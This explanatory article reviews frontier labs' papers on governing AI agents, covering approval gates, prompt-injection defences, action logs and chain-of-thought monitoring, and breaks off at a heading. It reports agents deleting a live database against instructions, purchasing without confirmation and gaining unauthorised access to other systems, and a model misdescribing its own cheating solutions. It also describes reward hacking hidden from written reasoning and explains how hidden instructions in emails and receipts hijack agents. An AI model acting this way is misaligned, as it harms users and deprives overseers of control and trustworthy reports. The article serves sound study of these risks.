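# Frontier AI labs' research on governing AI agents, and how to judge its sincerity

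## AI agents and the papers written about governing them

An AI agent, or agentic AI system, is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and tools with limited direct supervision. Businesses and individuals now use agents to write software, file expenses and manage email, among other tasks. An agent's mistakes therefore affect company accounts and other people's inboxes, while most chatbot mistakes appear only in the text shown to the user.

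Since 2023, the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, have published papers on how people should control agents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta have all done so. These governance papers propose how AI systems should be controlled and who should answer for them. They may be academic articles, white papers, blog posts or guides for corporate customers, and they have no legal force. The labs also sell or give away the agents that these proposals would restrain, so a reader has reason to ask what a given paper is for.

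### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot answers a question and then waits, whereas an agent runs in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes this loop as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting, and repeating until the agent finishes the task or needs a human's input.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an employee who asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude plans to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, categorise the expense and submit it through the company's system, then carries out those steps. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude has no record of the cap or of other rules that might apply, so it pauses and asks whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. If the employee agrees, Claude adds the policy to its plan and carries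 on. A chatbot could have explained how to fill in the claim form, but the employee would still have had to file it.

Anthropic divides an agent into a model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails the model operates under), tools such as email or expense software, and an environment, which determines what files and systems the agent can reach. Without tools, Claude can read a receipt but cannot file it. Anthropic says most policy debate centres on the model, although a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can undo the benefits of good training. Someone other than the lab often chooses the harness and the tools.

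Agents also differ from ordinary business software. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that processes invoices and finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and refer it to someone more senior. Conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover the case. The agent may infer that renewing would help it keep processing invoices, and try to pay. Its ability to work around obstacles, which is useful in the expense claim, would then commit the company to a contract that nobody authorised it to sign, even if the vendor and the amount are both within its limits.

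### Agenticness as a matter of degree

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI released in December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a scale of "agenticness" instead of sorting AI systems into agents and non-agents. They saw no clear line between an "agent" and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. A system has more agenticness the better it adapts, the more complex the goals and environments it can handle, and the less direct supervision it needs.

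The definition has four components. Goal complexity covers how hard the goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system can reach. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts text into "law" and "programming". Environmental complexity is higher when a task crosses several fields, involves many people, runs for a long time or needs several tools. A program that plays any board game expertly ranks higher on it than a chess program. Adaptability is the capacity to cope with the unexpected. A human customer-service representative still has more of it than an automated system that follows fixed rules. Independent execution is how far the system can reach its goals reliably without human help. The paper's example is a car with "level 3" automation, which can drive itself under certain circumstances.

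A system can rank high on one component and low on another. An expert chess program pursues a goal that most humans find very hard, but its environment is very simple. The expenses agent has a routine goal but a messy environment of photographs, company software and policy documents. It adapts when the system flags a charge, but it is only partly independent because it stops to ask.

Shavit and colleagues also say that agenticness does not imply consciousness or self-motivation, and they generally assume that humans set the goals. It does not require a body either, since many purely digital systems are more agentic than most robots.

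Treating agenticness as a scale is probably more accurate than drawing a line, but a statute that applies to "agents" needs a threshold, and the white paper doesn't give one. This is less of a problem for developers because, according to the white paper, many or all of its recommendations should hold under other definitions too.

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, define an assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. This definition makes serving the user part of an assistant's function. Shavit and colleagues separate how agentic a system is from its propensity to follow its user's goals, which they call "user-alignment", so a system can be highly agentic without being user-aligned. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025),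 in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, distinguish agents, which act, from standard language models, which mainly generate content.

Researchers outside the labs also use this vocabulary. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), whose authors include Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, appeared a month after OpenAI's white paper and defines agents as systems "capable of pursuing complex goals with limited supervision". The white paper credits earlier academic literature for the term "agentic AI systems". The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, acknowledges that "AI agent" still has no agreed definition. Its working definition covers any system that pursues a goal for a user with the help of external tools, which would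 include a chatbot with a search function.

### Developer, deployer and user

The white paper's other lasting contribution is dividing the people around an agent into three parties. The model developer trains the AI model, which broadly determines what the system can do and how it tends to behave. The system deployer builds and runs the product on top of that model, writing the standing instructions, connecting the tools and providing the interface. The user starts a particular agent and gives it its task.

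Shavit and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a scheduling assistant. OpenAI is the model developer because it developed GPT-4. It is also a system deployer because it runs the infrastructure that serves the model and connects it to tools, such as a place to execute code. A separate company is a system deployer too, because it builds the application, chooses the standing instructions and supplies an email template for the invitations. The customer who opens a session and states the scheduling requirements is the user.

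Even in this simple case, one company holds two roles and two companies share a role. If the application company had also fine-tuned the model (trained it further on its own data), it might have become a model developer as well. How companies that share a role should divide its duties is outside the paper's scope, and the paper warns against treating the three parties as a formula for assigning responsibility. It mentions other parties more briefly, including the compute provider, which operates the chips, and third parties who deal with the agent without having chosen to use it.

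The scheme is even harder to apply when agents delegate to other agents. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that a human may delegate to an agent, and an agent to another agent or to a human. They expect delegation between agents to become far more common. In their sense, delegation transfers authority, responsibility and accountability as well as splitting up a task. When one agent passes work to another, the instructions come from software, and the human user may be several steps away.

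### The main publications and their readers

In order of date, the main papers are these:

- December 2023: Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI proposed seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable, each with a list of unanswered questions.
- April 2024: Gabriel and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind and Google Research, surveyed the ethics of AI assistants in more than 200 pages.
- April 2025: Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presented a catalogue of the ways in which agents go wrong, which the company revised fourteen months later in Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026).
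- May 2025: Díaz and colleagues at Google argued that every agent needs well-defined human controllers, limited powers and observable actions.
- August 2025: Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* listed five principles, covering human control, transparency, alignment with human values, privacy and security.
- October 2025: Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gave developers a design rule against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides hostile instructions in content that an agent reads.
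- February 2026: Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out their framework for delegation.
- April 2026: Anthropic published its sequel, which shows how the company applies the August principles in its own products.
- June 2026: Google DeepMind addressed policymakers in "Three Layers of Agent Security", which covers single agents, systems of many agents and the wider ecosystem, as reported in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*.
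- August 2026: OpenAI issued its guide for companies that deploy agents.
- December 2026: Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) called on governments to make testing of the most advanced models mandatory, and asked that every agent have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and permissions limited to its task.

The subject changed over these three years. In 2023 Shavit and colleagues described increasingly agentic systems as "on the horizon" and explicitly left out methods for stopping attackers from hijacking an agent. By 2025 hijacking was a central concern at Google and the sole topic of Meta's post. Microsoft's paper of December 2026 opens with loss-of-control incidents from the previous six months.

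The papers also differ in their intended readers, who are often the best clue to a paper's purpose. Meta wrote for developers who must choose between designs for, say, an email assistant. OpenAI's 2026 guide is for chief information security officers, who decide whether an agent may enter a company's systems and are therefore also prospective customers. Gabriel and colleagues address recommendations to researchers, developers, policymakers and the public. Microsoft's latest paper is mainly for governments.

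The 2023 white paper was meant to inform regulation, contracts, insurance and the way courts think about the care each party owes. It was also meant to encourage outside researchers to take up the open questions. OpenAI's *Research into Agentic AI Systems*, a call for proposals that opened on 14 December 2023, offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for work on the issues in the paper and particularly welcomed academic, non-profit and independent applicants.

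### Three questions for a reader

A policymaker or journalist reading one of these papers has to work out what it proposes, whether the lab means it, and whether it affects regulation.

The papers differ in how firmly they state their proposals and in who would have to carry them out. Shavit and colleagues write mostly in "could" and "may", and present their practices as building blocks for a later agreement. Díaz and colleagues write that agents "must" have human controllers, but the summary by Díaz and Olive (2025) on Google's research site calls the same document an "aspirational framework". The first of OpenAI's seven practices, checking whether an agent suits the task, falls to the system deployer or the user. That may be sensible, since they know the task best, but it requires little of the model developer.

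The text alone does not settle whether a lab is sincere. A charitable reader can point out that OpenAI's paper calls its practices insufficient even for the risks of existing systems, admits that it has no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability, and invites outsiders to improve on it. People who only wanted to sell a product would be unlikely to write that way. A sceptic can point to where the paper came from. When OpenAI presented it to members of its online forum, the host introduced Shavit as part of the policy planning team in global affairs, the department that develops the company's strategies and policies on AI governance. Anthropic's two posts appear under the heading "Policy" and draw most of their examples from Claude products. None of this makes the proposals wrong, and a policy department may well employ serious researchers. But modest language takes little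 effort, and grants of this size are a small expense for a company like OpenAI. Better evidence comes from costly signals, meaning acts that would go against the interests of an insincere lab, and from what the lab builds and lobbies for.

A paper's influence on regulation is separate from its sincerity, since a sincere paper may change nothing and a self-serving one may end up in a statute and even do some good there. Influence is also hard to trace, partly because so many people use the same words. If a future law defines agents by complex goals and limited supervision, its drafters could have taken the phrase from OpenAI or from the academics who used nearly the same one a month later. Governments also produce their own frameworks. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has an appendix on managing the risks of agents,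 and any likeness to an American lab's principles would not be enough to show that the lab influenced it.

In the United States, AI labs advise the government on agent security and also cite its publications. Anthropic sent a submission on the subject to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, and has asked NIST to maintain shared tests of how well agents resist prompt injection. OpenAI's August 2026 guide cites CAISI's summary of the responses it received on agent security. A company can help shape an official document and later cite it as an independent authority, so a reader who finds a lab and a regulator in agreement has to check which of them published the view first.

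## Deciding what an agent may do before it starts

The first three of the seven practices in OpenAI's 2023 white paper apply before an agent begins work. The first is to test whether the agent suits the task, the second is to limit its actions and decide which of them need human approval, and the third is to set how it behaves when its instructions don't cover a case. Shavit and colleagues divide these jobs among the system deployer, the user and the model developer, and often name more than one party for the same job. A job can therefore go undone because each party expects another to do it.

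To see what the practices involve, suppose a company buys an agent from a software vendor to file expense claims for all staff who travel. The vendor built the agent on a frontier lab's model. The lab is the model developer, the vendor is the system deployer, and each employee who gives the agent receipts is a user.

### Testing whether the agent suits the task

Shavit and colleagues assign this test to the system deployer or the user. In the expenses case, the employer would probably run it on behalf of its staff, although the three-party scheme has no separate role for an employer. The tester has to decide whether the agent can do the task reliably in all the conditions it is likely to meet, such as faded receipts, foreign currencies and hotel bills that mix room charges with meals. Shavit and colleagues accept lower reliability when little is at stake, provided the interface gives users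 realistic expectations.

An agent that rarely gets a step wrong can still fail often on a long task, because a single uncorrected mistake may spoil the result. Suppose an expense claim has ten receipts and each takes five steps, for a total of 50. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and mistakes on different steps are independent, about 60% of claims (0.99⁵⁰) will be free of errors. To raise that to 95%, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time (the fiftieth root of 0.95), or make about one mistake in a thousand steps instead of one in a hundred.

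In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) reverse this calculation to find the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate. The length in steps is ln(s)/ln(p), where s is the success rate and p is the reliability of each step. At 99% reliability per step, an agent has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, but it reaches 95% success only on tasks of about five. At 99.9%, those lengths grow to about 693 and 51. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% therefore determines whether the agent can file a whole claim, even though it looks trivial on a test of single steps.

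The formula assumes that reliability stays constant throughout the task and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption on real models. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a number, then supplied words one at a time and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but among those that answered without first reasoning in writing, even the best had made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. Reliability fell as the runs went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted errors in the record of the model's earlier answers. These errors did not make models that reasoned first less reliable, and one of those models, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps.

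So the formula is too optimistic for a system whose mistakes lead to more mistakes, and too pessimistic for one that notices them or for a task in which the expense software rejects a malformed amount and lets the agent try again. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, call independent compounding a useful null model rather than a confirmed law. They point to Vending-Bench, a long test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of errors and rarely recovered. An average success rate would hide that pattern, which is a reason to run the same test many times and study the worst results.

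A tester also has to choose between testing an agent's parts and testing the whole. Shavit and colleagues describe a company that built an agent for troubleshooting Amazon's cloud services and wrote separate tests for gathering information, doing calculations and reasoning. A tester could likewise check separately how the expense agent reads receipts, chooses categories and fills in the form. These tests take fairly little effort and show which part is at fault. But an agent can pass all of them and still combine the parts badly, for instance by reading an amount correctly in euros and entering it in a field for dollars. A test that runs from photograph to submitted claim would catch this, though it takes more effort and makes the cause harder to find. Shavit and colleagues conclude that there are few better options than an end-to-end test in conditions as close as possible to real use. If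 there are too many subtasks to test, they suggest starting with the risky ones, such as payments.

Even a thorough end-to-end test can mislead if it is run only once. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Most models still performed well when tools failed, but some did worse when the instructions were reworded with the same meaning. In a customer-service simulation, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, a concern for anyone buying an expense agent. The newest models committed the fewest violations overall. The study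 covers only two sets of tasks, and the customer-service set has just 26, so its ranking of particular models is less trustworthy than its method.

How reliable an agent must be depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an unattended system. Published measures of capability don't establish how much reliability is enough either. METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, relates an agent's chance of success to the time a human expert would need for the task in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The usually quoted figure is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If errors occurred at a constant rate, an agent that completed five-hour tasks half the time would reach 95% success only on tasks of about 22 minutes.

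Failures of suitability testing usually appear after deployment. Miscategorised dinners, for example, can build up in the accounts for months before an auditor finds them. Other failures can be sudden. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. Its makers had judged it capable, but nothing technical prevented it from ignoring the instruction.

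### Forbidden actions, time-outs and isolation

Shavit and colleagues expect deployers and users to rely on firmer limits while testing remains immature. The simplest is to rule out some actions altogether. They suggest that agents should not control weapons, and the vendor of an expense agent could leave out any tool for making payments. A time-out stops the agent after a set period until a human reviews its work and restarts it, which guards against agents left running by accident. Isolation, or sandboxing, confines the agent to an environment with few outside connections. The expense agent might have access to the receipts folder and the expense system but not the rest of the network.

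The model developer can train such limits into the model, the system deployer can build them into the software, and the user can turn on more. All of them make the agent less useful. For example, an expense agent without access to the shared drive can't look up the cap on hotel rates, so it has to ask the employee.

People notice when a limit is too tight, because the agent stops and someone complains, but they may not notice when it is too loose. Shavit and colleagues warn that an agent allowed to send email could get round a prohibition by persuading a person to take the forbidden action for it. They recommend that deployers restrict the agent's contact with the outside world to monitored channels. In 2023 they also doubted that existing sandboxes would contain highly capable agents. That worry became more pressing in 2026, when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations'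 systems in four incidents that Anthropic has since assessed.

### Approval gates and the rubber stamp

An approval gate is a point where the agent must stop until a human authorises the next action. Shavit and colleagues recommend gates for decisions that are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error, such as a large and irreversible payment. A gate can fail to stop the agent. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

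Probably the more common failure is that the system asks for approval and the person gives it without properly reviewing the request. Reviewers need enough context to understand each request and enough time to think about it, and they have less of both as requests multiply. An employee who confirms each of 50 steps in a claim learns that the right answer is nearly always yes. By the fortieth request, the employee may be clicking without reading and miss the one bad request, which looks much like the others. Shavit and colleagues feared that approval would become a "rubber stamp" and asked whether minimum review times might help, but they left the question open.

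In its August 2025 framework, Anthropic explained that its coding agent, Claude Code, could read files freely but had to ask before changing code or systems. Users could give it lasting permission for routine tasks they trusted it with. In Anthropic's chat and desktop apps, users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". An employee could let Claude read a calendar without asking but require approval before it sends an invitation. In the expenses case, Claude could read receipts freely but need approval to submit a claim.

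Per-action settings reduce the number of approval requests, but a long task may still generate dozens. Anthropic therefore added Plan Mode to Claude Code, in which the agent sets out everything it intends to do and the user edits and approves the whole plan. For an expense claim, the employee would see the receipts, proposed categories and total before anything happened. This directs the user's attention to where it is likely to be most useful. But a plan covers only what the agent foresaw. If the expense system unexpectedly rejects the hotel charge, the employee has to notice the problem in time or rely on the agent to come back and ask.

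Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), whereas users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude not to ask again about system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

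The 97% figure doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless and an attentive reviewer would also approve most of them. Users may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the proposed design. Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with the worry about rubber-stamping. An automatic classifier used as a monitor blocked 89% of the same commands.

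The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not damage anything they owned. Engineers might take more care with their own company's systems, so 13.6% may underestimate their usual vigilance. The artificial environment less easily explains the decline over a session. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

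Based on these results, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because an agent that doesn't stop gets more done. Anthropic says in the announcement that business customers who adopted the new mode complete about 25% more code changes. But it also advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and its engineers had earlier written that the classifier missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which Claude had overstepped. The evidence shows that asking about everything is a weak safeguard, but the experiment did not test whether a few well-chosen requests, each with proper context, would do better than a classifier.

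### Two rival ways to draw the line

If humans can review only a few of an agent's requests, someone has to decide which ones. Meta and Google proposed different methods for this in 2025, both with prompt injection in mind.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two looks at the combination of powers an agent holds. Meta lists three properties:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
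- [C] it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session. If the task needs all three, a human or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. Suppose a spam email contains hidden instructions to collect the contents of an inbox and forward them to a stranger. The attack works only if the agent reads the spam, can see the private messages and can send mail. A developer can prevent it by accepting email only from trusted senders, by keeping private data out of the agent's reach, or by letting the agent send messages only to trusted recipients or after a human has checked the draft.

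Meta applies the rule to three hypothetical agents. A travel assistant searches the web and knows the user's private details, so it needs confirmation before booking anything. A research assistant that browses freely runs in a sandbox without the user's logins. A coding agent with access to live systems reads only data whose authors the company can vouch for.

The expense agent has all three properties. It reads documents that hotels and restaurants wrote, including photographed receipts, and any of them could contain hidden instructions. It sees the employee's financial details and the company's policies, and it submits claims. Under Meta's rule, then, either a human has to approve the submission or the vendor has to remove one of the three properties, perhaps by having the agent prepare drafts that the employee sends.

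The rule is useful because a developer can apply it before building anything, and an outsider can check the answer. But a security researcher who commented on the email example asked how Meta would distinguish spam from private messages in the same inbox, since a design that admits one and excludes the other must be able to tell them apart. The rule also allows an agent to combine untrustworthy inputs with the power to change things, as long as it has no access to private data or sensitive systems. Such an agent could still post abuse or flood a website with bogus forms. Meta says that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and that some background tasks have no convenient point at which to involve a human. For such tasks, it is researching oversight by other AI systems, much as Anthropic has done.

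Google enforces the principle of limited powers by checking each action an agent tries to take. Díaz and colleagues describe a "policy engine", conventional software outside the AI model that intercepts each action before it takes effect. The engine applies fixed rules about the type of action, the context and what the agent has done before, then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. In the paper's example, it blocks any purchase over $500 and asks for confirmation of those between $100 and $500. Another rule might stop an agent from emailing outsiders just after it has read data from a suspicious source. The engine doesn't reason as a language model does, so an attacker can't use persuasive text to get around a rule.

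A company could adapt those thresholds to expense claims. An agent would file a $25 taxi fare on its own, ask the employee to confirm a $180 hotel bill and leave a $900 flight for a person to file. The employee would see perhaps two requests per trip, few enough to read. But Díaz and colleagues admit that such rules are hard to write for a wide range of actions and that fixed rules miss context. Sending an email after reading a document may be what the user asked for or a theft of data, and a simple rule can't separate the two cases. Google therefore adds a second layer, in which AI models look for signs of attack or predict whether a plan will end badly, though Díaz and colleagues concede that this layer can't give guarantees.

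The independent developer Simon Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, praised the policy engine because it requires confirmation only where the risk justifies it, which spares users the fatigue of confirming everything. He was sceptical of the second layer because he had trouble seeing what defences without guarantees add to security. He also doubted Google's proposal that an agent's permissions should change with the task, so that an agent helping with creative writing would lose the power to delete files. The only method he could think of was for another AI model to adjust the permissions, and a prompt injection could influence that model too. His most basic objection was that Google requires developers to clearly separate a user's commands from untrusted content, which current language models can't do reliably. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge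 this limitation elsewhere in their paper.

Meta's rule is probably the better basis for a first review or a procurement checklist, because it reduces a design to three yes-or-no questions. Google's method suits a company that has already decided it needs an agent with all three powers. The two can also work together, since Meta's rule identifies when an agent needs supervision and Google's engine can keep the number of requests low enough for that supervision to be effective. But both still send their hardest cases to a person with a confirmation button, and Anthropic's experiment suggests this may achieve little if the button appears too often.

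### Default behaviour when the instructions run out

No set of limits covers everything, so an agent also needs sensible default behavior. Shavit and colleagues assign this mainly to the model developer, who can train it into the model. The system deployer can add to it through standing instructions. They leave open how the two should share responsibility, particularly when the deployer uses the model for something the developer never intended.

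They propose two defaults. An agent should prefer the least disruptive action that still achieves its goal, unless the user asks for something more drastic. For example, it should assume that users would rather it didn't spend their money. When it is unsure what the user wants, it should ask, especially if the answer would change what it does next.

Suppose the expense system rejects a $320 hotel bill because the cap is $250 a night. The agent could split the bill into two smaller claims, which the system would accept, relabel part of the charge as meals, or save the claim as a draft and ask the employee what to do. Only saving the draft leaves everything as it was. An agent with good defaults would choose that option even if the vendor never thought to write a rule against splitting bills.

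Poor defaults are hard to spot because the resulting actions look like initiative. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to organise some files and finds that it has deleted apparent duplicates and rebuilt the folders. In two cases adapted from the company's incident log, agents trying to do what the user had asked guessed at details the request left out. One was told to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a code project, and tried to delete copies on the shared server. The other was told to cancel "my job" and tried to delete the job with the closest name, which could have been someone else's.

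An agent that asks too often is tiresome, and its questions may draw out private information. Shavit and colleagues add that a better understanding of the user doesn't guarantee better conduct, since some models tell people what they seem to want to hear. An expense agent that does this might label a dinner with friends as client entertainment because the employee seemed to want that.

Anthropic trains Claude to ask rather than assume by putting it in ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause. The company's evidence on how this works in use comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), one of the few large studies of what agents do outside the laboratory. Its researchers used two sources from late 2025 and early 2026. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command, by agents that Anthropic's customers had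 built on its models. This sample covers many industries but shows each action in isolation. The second was a set of about 500,000 Claude Code sessions, which the researchers could follow in full. To protect privacy, Claude classified the records and people did not read them.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users interrupted it only slightly more often on complex tasks, so most of the additional pauses came from the agent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect the count.

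Claude stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, and to collect diagnostic information or test results in 21%. Only 11% of stops were requests for approval before an action. Many stops are therefore part of ordinary collaboration, which makes a doubling of them weaker evidence of caution than it first appears. A better test would measure how often Claude stopped just before a mistake, which the study doesn't do.

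In the same study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the data also fit other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and 17% of all interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

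Among customers' own agents, human involvement fell as tasks got harder, from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the complex ones. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the output before using it. Expense claims can't be tested that way, so habits that are safe in programming may not be safe in an employer's finance department.

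Anthropic drew a recommendation for policymakers from these results, six months before it changed its own default. It advised them not to require human approval of every action, which would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and to focus on whether humans are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. The later experiment with paid testers supports the advice against requiring approval of every action, and under such a law people would probably approve many actions without reading them. The advice also suits Anthropic commercially, because it sells agents built to run for hours. If legislators follow it, human oversight will depend almost entirely on whether people can see what an agent is doing and stop it in time.

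## Watching, tracing and stopping an agent at work

The remaining four practices in OpenAI's 2023 white paper apply once an agent is running. Legibility means that people can read what the agent did and why. In automatic monitoring, a second system reviews the agent's actions and written reasoning. Attributability is the ability to trace an action to a person or organisation responsible for it, and interruptibility is the ability to halt the agent at any time without causing harm. Shavit and colleagues give most of this work to the system deployer, which in the expenses example is the software vendor. The practices depend on one another. A monitor needs readable records, and an employee needs to know that something is wrong before a stop button is much use.

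### Action logs

Shavit and colleagues want the deployer to give users a ledger of everything the agent has done. For an expense claim, it might show that the agent read ten receipts, looked up the hotel cap, entered $180 under accommodation and submitted the form. The agent doesn't have to wait for anyone to read the ledger, so a ledger can cover many more actions than approval gates can. But the employee sees a mistake only after the agent has made it, so actions that people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. A ledger is enough for a draft claim, which the employee can delete, but not for a payment to a stranger.

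The deployer could also expose what the agent received, including data from tools and messages from other agents. If a restaurant's receipt contains hidden instructions, a record of inputs helps an investigator find where the agent changed course. Such records are sensitive. An expense agent's log, for example, would hold travel dates, spending and perhaps the name of a clinic. Casper and Mindermann (2026) note in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that attackers can target the logs. Google had already recognised this problem in its own security paper. The Singapore paper had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of the main frontier labs.

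Casper and Mindermann distinguish between a record that lets someone reconstruct events and one that people can understand. A list of every tool call may be enough for an auditor with plenty of time but useless to a busy employee. They favour interfaces that combine a summary of the agent's plan, the tools it used and signs of whether it followed policy. In China, an alliance of AI developers has promised to alert users to critical operations as they happen, which puts less of the burden on users.

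### Written reasoning and what drove the action

Many agents also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, in ordinary language before they act. This can reveal things that a ledger leaves out. If the ledger shows two hotel claims of $160 each, the reasoning might show that the agent split a single $320 bill to get under the $250 cap.

Reading an agent's written reasoning only helps if that reasoning reflects what drove the action. Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023 that models sometimes don't rely on their written reasoning, and that reading it may give users a false sense of security. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) added evidence from models that reason at length before they answer. Users can't rely on asking the agent to explain itself afterwards either, because Shavit and colleagues expect it to make up an explanation.

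A small experiment from November 2026 illustrates how convincing an agent's own account can be. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tasks that it could cheat on. When an automatic grader marked some attempts as cheating, peralice read what the model had written about them and at first suspected bugs in the grader. But the model's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solutions did. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is still a good reason to compare an agent's account with its actions before believing either the account or a complaint about it.

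Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported that training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. During training, a model may learn reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly. Google analysed an existing training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. It found that signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

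The two increases compound. If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Nearly two-thirds of shortcuts still left some trace in the reasoning, so it was still worth reading, but it was a much less reliable guide to shortcuts than before.

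Google also examined a comparable run in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The main run was small and no production model came out of it, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. But the same effect is likely elsewhere, because a model that loses points for writing about a shortcut can avoid the loss by not mentioning it.

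Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to the result and raised a related concern. Google's Gemini models generally score higher than OpenAI's on a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. A high score doesn't mean that a model conceals anything, but its reasoning becomes weaker evidence as its control increases.

These findings complicate the division of labour in the white paper. The vendor of the expense agent decides whether to show employees its reasoning, but only the model developer knows whether training put pressure on that reasoning. The vendor can't discover this by reading the output, so it has to ask the developer and trust the answer.

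Even honest reasoning may be too long to read. Shavit and colleagues described agents that produced thousands of words per action, and thought future systems might work better if they reasoned in compressed forms that people can't follow. They left open whether all agents should have to reason and communicate with one another in natural language, which would make audits easier but might make agents slower or less capable. Google's result suggests that such a rule would not be enough, because the penalised model's reasoning was still in plain language.

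### Automatic monitoring

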